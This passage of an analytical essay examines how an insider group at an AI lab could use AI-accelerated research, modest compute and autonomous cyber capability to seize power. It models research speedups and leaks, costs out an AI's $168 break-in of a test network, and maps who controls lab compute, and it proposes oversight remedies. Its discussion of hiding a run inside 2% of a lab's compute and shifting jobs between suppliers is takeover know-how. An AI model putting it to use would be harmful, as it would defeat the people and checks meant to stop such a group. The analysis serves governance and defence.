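The methods must then improve three times as fast. If they had supplied two-thirds of progress, they would need to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

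Finding methods also takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten times. This is close to the twelvefold increase in personal productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, to which METR gave little weight.

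In the earlier *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt also estimated that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and research also needs compute for experiments.

Cotra's square root is only one possible assumption. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use a more general formula called a constant elasticity of substitution production function. In a simplified form, it is

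R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

R is the pace of research, K is the compute available for experiments and L is labour, whether human or AI. The share a sets how much compute matters at the start. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers wait for chips.

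Suppose K, L and R all start at 1, a is one half, and the lab adds AI labour but no chips.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much labour gives almost all of the possible gain, so a group with a million AI researchers would be barely faster than a group with a thousand. At an elasticity of 2.58, more AI labour continues to help a great deal.

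Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI labs as chips became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the labs responded by shifting strongly towards chips, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu first counted all research compute and got an elasticity of 2.58. They then counted how many experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so much that cheaper chips bought few additional experiments of that size, and the estimate was about −0.1. A negative value makes no sense in this model, so the estimate is effectively zero.

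The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to be large. Davidson argues that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, while Josephson warns that the most valuable methods may look useless at small scale. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab that doubles its training efficiency can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. But if it uses the gain to build more capable models and needs to test ideas on those, compute becomes a bottleneck again.

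Neither estimate is strong evidence about research done by AIs. Four companies are a small sample, and humans did nearly all the labour in the period studied. No lab had ever received ten times as much labour without also getting more chips.

METR's result makes a very low elasticity less likely. If 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration came from AI, then AI alone sped up overall progress about 1.7 times. Methods would then have had to improve 2.1 times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, or 2.4 times as fast if they had supplied half. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal shares, research could at most double in speed, which is less than these figures require, and with an elasticity of zero it could not speed up at all. But a slightly smaller share for compute would raise the ceiling enough to fit the data, and METR's finding about training compute does not show how quickly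 Anthropic's compute for experiments grew. If the true acceleration was only 1.3-fold, even an elasticity of 0.5 would fit.

Mowshowitz writes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at about $800 billion and interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the improvement of AI. The spending suggests that Anthropic does not expect clever research to replace chips, and it evidently expects to need both.

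### What scale-dependent methods imply

The MIT study of scale-dependent pretraining methods supports the case for compute, but may not settle the matter. Forethought, which used an earlier version of the study, compares algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025 under two scenarios. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold (roughly 3.3-fold a year) with compute growing as it actually did, but would have improved only 155-fold (roughly 1.9-fold a year) if training runs had been fixed at 10¹⁸ operations.

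Even the lower figure may be too high for a group with a fixed number of chips. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and progress at a fixed scale was far slower without that change. A group that could not increase its compute might use up the methods that work at its scale and then wait a long time for another invention as important as the transformer.

But Forethought explains that the same facts can also support the view that progress on fixed compute would be faster. If larger training runs make new kinds of methods useful, the record at 10¹⁸ operations is weak evidence of what researchers could find at 10²⁷. A frontier lab that stopped adding chips today would still have an enormous amount of compute by past standards, so its AI researchers might find many methods that nobody could have tested in 2017.

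How much compute an insider group has is therefore a separate question from whether that compute is growing. A large, fixed cluster might be enough for the group to find years' worth of new methods, or the group might soon run out of methods it can find with that cluster. Past progress cannot show which would happen, because no frontier lab has held its compute constant for long.

### Two labs and a six-month leak

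Suppose AI lets one lab find methods faster than another. Whether that lab's lead keeps growing depends on how much faster it finds them and how quickly they leak.

Suppose two labs start with equal compute and the same methods. Each new method makes training 20% more efficient, and the gains multiply. The slower lab finds six methods a year, which triples its efficiency, while the leader finds twelve. Each lab gets the other's methods six months after they are discovered.

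After six months nothing has leaked yet. The leader has found six methods and the rival three, so the leader is ahead by three methods, or 1.2³ ≈ 1.7 times in efficiency. From then on, old methods leak as fast as the labs find new ones. The leader always has six methods that are less than six months old, and the rival has three. The lead stays at

1.2^((12 − 6) × 0.5) ≈ 1.7

where 12 and 6 are the labs' yearly discoveries and 0.5 is the delay in years. (The answer is the same if the rival's three methods are rediscoveries of some of the leader's six.) The leader finds methods twice as fast for as long as the example runs, but its lead never exceeds 1.7. A rival with 70% more compute could cancel it.

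If the leader sped up, it might find 6, 8, 10 and 12 methods in successive half-years while the rival still found three in each. Its lead would then grow without limit, because each half-year would produce more secrets than the last.

The rival's research would probably speed up too, because leaked methods would improve its AI. Suppose that after the first six months, the rival always works at the speed the leader had six months earlier. If the leader still adds two methods every six months, its lead now settles at 1.2², or about 1.4. If the leader's speed instead doubles every six months, its lead grows faster and faster, even though the rival follows the same path six months later.

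| Months since the start | Constant speeds | Leader adds two methods per half-year, rival stays constant | Leader adds two methods per half-year, rival follows | Leader doubles its speed every half-year, rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 79 |

The last column assumes that good methods never run out and that experiments never have to wait for chips, so it is not a forecast. It holds only if labour can substitute for compute. If the two are complements, the leader's speed eventually levels off and the lead settles again.

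METR's estimate does not show which column the real labs are in. It compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show that Anthropic is twice as fast as OpenAI. Also, a single doubling of speed fits the first column if the pace then stays constant. Cotra expects more acceleration, reasoning that each better model will speed up the researchers further, but says the process might slow because, as easy ideas run out, AI has to provide more and more extra labour just to maintain the new pace.

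Among released models, the frontier's lead over open-weight models shows little sign of widening so far. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were an average of three months behind. If the frontier had then doubled its pace while open-weight developers kept to the old pace, the lag would have reached seven or eight months a year later. Yet by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it in November 2026. The two measures use different benchmarks, and neither includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which might be further ahead. Still, open-weight developers must have sped up as well.

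A longer delay before leaks would help the leader even if research speeds stayed constant. If methods took a year to reach the rival instead of six months, the lead in the first example would settle at 3.0. Automation could lengthen the delay, because fewer people would need to know each method and AI agents do not leave to join competitors. An insider group might then benefit from both faster discovery and longer-lasting secrets.

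That combination did not yet exist in October 2026. METR reported that AI could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". A small group that wanted a steady supply of new techniques therefore still needed many of the lab's human researchers, any of whom could leave, talk or refuse to help. If the group hid its work from them, it would lose much of the speed that METR measured.

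## How much compute a small group would need, and who could cut it off

An insider group that already has a powerful model still needs compute to run it, and the amount varies widely by task. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In December, the UK's AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. A group could hide a job like the break-in much more easily, and losing access to a large cluster wouldn't prevent it.

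### A $168 break-in

The network was the hardest AISI had built. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI reports that both models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI tested them without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. In July, AISI had also acknowledged that its test networks had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts.

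A real company might therefore be much harder to break into. But even if the attack took a hundred times as much compute, it would cost $16,800, which many individuals could pay.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, and running more copies of it might not have helped. The average compute needed for one success is the compute used per attempt divided by the chance that an attempt works. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore needs a thousand attempts on average, compared with one for a model that always succeeds. If a model cannot do the task at all, adding chips does not help. For this kind of task, the right model matters much more than a large cluster.

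### A proof that took 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. OpenAI also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

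OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, and Willison calculated that this would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, nearly 39,000 times as much as the break-in. The true cost could be quite different, because OpenAI used a stronger internal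 model and has not published what it costs to run.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, at about $7.40 each. Some agents joined late, so the actual total was probably lower and the cost per agent-hour higher. The table uses the $7.40 rate for both the Euler problem and a much larger hypothetical job.

| Job | Agent-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Break into AISI's network | – | $168 |
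| Solve the Euler problem | 5,000 | $37,000 |
| Solve the Navier–Stokes problem | Up to 880,000 | $6.5 million |
| Run a million agents for a year | 8.8 billion | $65 billion |

### Why some jobs need a large cluster

A deadline is one reason to use many chips at once. A hundred agents would need about a year to do 880,000 agent-hours of work, even if they divided it as efficiently as 10,000 agents did. A patient group could do some large jobs on a small cluster if rivals did not finish first, but a group that needed an answer during a coup could not wait that long.

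Other jobs would need compute indefinitely. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might fail if a new ruler could replace the workers with AI. Those AI systems would have to keep running for as long as the ruler needed them, like the million agents in the table's last row. An insider group might therefore need little compute to break into important systems but a great deal to govern afterwards. But by then the group might control the data centres through the state.

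Even the Navier–Stokes run took little compute compared with training a frontier model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If OpenAI's model used a trillion parameters for each token, which is only an assumption, writing 130 billion tokens would take 2.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about a two-thousandth of Greenblatt's lower guess for training Claude Mythos Preview. The model would also need compute to read all those messages. Even so, a rival trying to repeat the work would probably find it harder to get the model than to run it.

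A few senior people who decide which projects get chips could perhaps hide such a run inside a lab by passing it off as an ordinary experiment. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $4.5 million an hour, based on figures from the company's stock-market filing reported in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A $6.5 million run spread over 88 hours would have used less than 2% of Anthropic's computing budget for those hours. Running a million agents for a year would cost more than one and a half times Anthropic's entire annual computing budget at that rate, so customers and staff would notice.

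### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes method

OpenAI may have had help from an idea that began outside the company. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year working together privately on related problems. They built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had seen a possible way to break the equations using the outside force, a term most experts leave out. On August 15, Buckmaster and Alpöge used this approach to show that the Euler equations can break down. They had not yet published the result when rumours about it reached OpenAI.

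Buckmaster finds the timing and the choice of method suspicious. OpenAI started its run on September 1, the day it heard the rumours, and its proof also relied on an outside force. Buckmaster thinks almost nobody else was using that approach, and doubts that a model given only the problem statement would choose it within days. The two mathematicians had been putting their drafts into Codex, but Buckmaster does not claim to know whether OpenAI used them.

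OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours prompted the effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw the unpublished work. It gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force. Its Euler proof used no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's did. OpenAI cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considers it unlikely. Live Science reported OpenAI's position that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months, a period that includes the August breakthrough, could not have influenced the model (*Why would you ruin your career?*).

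The public evidence does not show that OpenAI used the private drafts. The official problem statement already offered a version with an outside force, and the agents could probably have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers online. But the rumours clearly influenced where OpenAI put its compute. The rumours were also partly wrong, and OpenAI mistakenly believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes itself.

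A vague and inaccurate hint was therefore enough to send OpenAI, with its very large cluster, after the right problem, and it had an answer within four days. It was fast partly because of its many chips and partly because it had a better model than Buckmaster and Alpöge could use. Buckmaster and Alpöge still solved a version that OpenAI had not. On November 20, as the mathematician Terence Tao described, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the problem without any outside force.

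Customers type unpublished work into a lab's products every day, while the lab's own research stays private. An insider group that could read customers' data could collect outsiders' ideas without revealing its own. OpenAI denies that anyone did this to Buckmaster, but a lab's own rules and access controls are the main safeguards against it.

### What Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff

The people with legal authority over a lab may not be able to exercise that authority if someone else has the chips. On November 17, 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, Microsoft announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join it to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned, in a letter that cited Microsoft's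 assurance of jobs for all of them. Altman was back in charge within five days.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing power and had a licence to use its technology. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff was credible because they could have continued much of their work at Microsoft, leaving the board in charge of a company with few employees. Microsoft did not need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power.

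Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had to find their own chips after their founders left OpenAI. A team leaving OpenAI in 2023 could have gone straight to Microsoft, which already had both the chips and the rights to OpenAI's technology. But Microsoft was negotiating with almost all of OpenAI's workforce. It might not have made the same offer to a handful of executives, especially if their colleagues had objected to what they were doing.

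### Who controls Anthropic's machines

Anthropic depends on several suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft almost $45 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. All three also compete with Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first.

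Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence by leasing dedicated data centres. Its partners will still secure the buildings and power and manage the sites, so the change will give it more suppliers but not complete control.

SpaceX can end its arrangement more easily. Its stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements in May that either side could end on 90 days' notice. With later additions, Anthropic's payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX could take back the first part of the computing capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that SpaceX might want the capacity for training Grok.

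Elon Musk has also claimed that SpaceX can reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the press release, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that the contract contained one. If the clause exists, SpaceX, a competitor of Anthropic, may get to decide what counts as harm.

A 90-day notice period is far too long to stop a coup that takes days. A data-centre operator could disconnect the machines at once and argue about the contract later, but it would first have to know that something was wrong. Suppliers can see how much capacity Anthropic uses, but probably not whether a particular job is an experiment or part of a plot. Anthropic has software that distributes its work among different suppliers' chips, so if one supplier cut Anthropic off, a group that needed only 2% of the company's compute could move the job to another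 supplier. To stop the group, the suppliers would have to act together, or someone with authority over all of them would have to step in.

Anthropic's shareholders have much less direct influence over the machines. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the seven founders hold one special share through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast the same way as the public's, so any four founders who agree can win most shareholder votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

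Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that normally carry no votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google invested about $10 billion more when Anthropic went public in November, and that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, invested about $1 billion. Their influence comes mainly from supplying equipment and the money Anthropic needs to pay for it.

| Who | Legal position | Day-to-day allocation of compute | Power to stop the machines |
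|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of most shareholder votes | Considerable, for those running the company | Can order staff to stop a job |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | None | Only through the board, which can replace executives |
| Cloud and data-centre companies | Own or manage the machines | None within Anthropic's capacity | Can disconnect them, perhaps in breach of contract |
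| US government | Can restrict access to models under export law | None | Can issue orders, but others must carry them out |

The people who divide up the compute each day are the most useful allies for an insider group, or its most likely members, because they can move 2% of the chips to a new project without a shareholder vote. An insider group at Google or SpaceX would also face little risk that an outside supplier would cut off its compute, because those companies train models in their own data centres.

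### The June 2026 order

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off a model. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

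The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon was among the companies that had raised the concern. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, thus helped bring about a shutdown without cutting off access to its own machines.

The order partly affected internal use. It explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees but, as Anthropic described it, not its American employees. The company mentioned no requirement to delete the models or stop training them. Outsiders cannot check the exact wording because the government never published it.

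Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the order. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, which would explain why the order distinguished between employees by nationality. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rules, read broadly, could also cover foreign staff who develop or maintain a company's AI infrastructure.

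On June 26, the government let Anthropic's foreign employees and more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. DW reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

For two weeks, the order cut off customers and foreign staff from Mythos 5, while American staff could apparently keep using it. A group of American insiders might have welcomed this. But Cisco and a few other early testers outside the lab kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*.

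Very few officials had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter without a review by other agencies, and that a senior Commerce official told Congress the law did not require one. This speed would be useful against a dangerous group inside a company. But if the group included senior officials, those officials could use the same power to take a model away from everyone else.

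Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite disagreeing with it, but a group already planning to seize power might refuse. If it did, the government would need the data-centre operators to disconnect the machines, or police to enter the buildings, and it would have to find out which of the many sites the group was using.

### Matching remedies to advantages

Publishing a lab's methods would mainly help against an advantage that came from a secret technique, and it would not give anyone a model the lab kept private. Forethought's main recommendations do not include publishing methods. They concentrate on who can use the models and what outsiders know about them.

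Forethought recommends sharing a lab's capabilities with several independent parties. This can work even when an advantage depends on having a lot of compute, because the lab has already paid to train the model, but the other parties still need compute to run it. A watchdog with $168 could check whether a model can break into AISI's network, but it could not keep up with a group running 10,000 agents. Labs would therefore have to provide a large compute allowance along with access, as Anthropic did for its partners in Project Glasswing.

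It also matters who picks the independent parties. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, and the government approved the institutions that regained Mythos 5 in June. Neither arrangement would protect much against a group made up of the people doing the choosing. Forethought wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and to ensure that nobody commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from several providers would protect against a single lab whose models had a hidden loyalty, provided the other labs' models did not share it.

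Forethought also wants labs to disclose how they use their compute. If labs had to tell an outside body about every project that used more than 1% of their compute for several days, a run like the Navier–Stokes one would have been reported at Anthropic's scale. The $168 break-in cost about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in a seventh of a second, so no practical report on compute would reveal it.

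For capabilities that need little compute, labs need controls on individual users. AISI ran its test with safeguards off, and an insider group would also want a model without them. Forethought recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives from accessing such models without authorisation. It also recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and auditing them for secret loyalties. A log of who used an unrestricted model would be more useful here than any measure of computing power, as long as the people recorded in it could not edit it.

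Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It expects government oversight and technically enforced terms of service to last longer, because neither side can remove them alone. It also thinks leaders may be less likely to consider seizing power if they never see a clear opportunity.

### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally before any release. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state, normally every three months. The law protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

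New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in 13 minutes.

Neither law makes a lab report how it divides its compute among projects or which employees can use an unreleased model. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a group could take over a government without doing either. An executive with full authorisation to use a private model might misuse it without causing a reportable incident until it was too late to stop them.

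The whistleblower rules may therefore protect better against an insider group than the reporting rules do. A colleague who noticed an unexplained project could warn the authorities without waiting for an incident. This protection would weaken as AI replaced such colleagues.

### When openness helps dangerous outsiders

Openness can also help attackers outside the labs. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises AISI's warning that open-weight models give defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Nobody controls access to these models, and users can easily remove their safeguards. If a lab published the weights of a model that could break into a company for $168, criminals could use it without a cluster or special knowledge.

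This objection is strong against publishing the weights of dangerous models but weaker against publishing training methods, because most criminals could not afford to train a frontier model even with complete instructions. Rival labs and governments could, and some of them might be dangerous too. Small groups could also benefit indirectly if a company used the published methods to build a model and then released its weights.

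The objection is weakest against giving a few independent institutions access to a model that remains on the lab's machines. An insider group needs an advantage over the people who could stop it, so giving those people the same model reduces the group's power. A criminal who wants to rob a company gains nothing from this unless an institution leaks or misuses its access. That risk grows with the number of institutions, so a handful of well-secured ones would be better than hundreds.

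Reports on compute could stay confidential as well. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence, much of which the company redacted from the public version. An outside body could likewise inspect a lab's records to learn which projects used the chips, without publishing anything that would help a competitor. The public would have to trust the inspectors, which is a good reason to have more than one group of them and to let neither the lab nor the president appoint them all.
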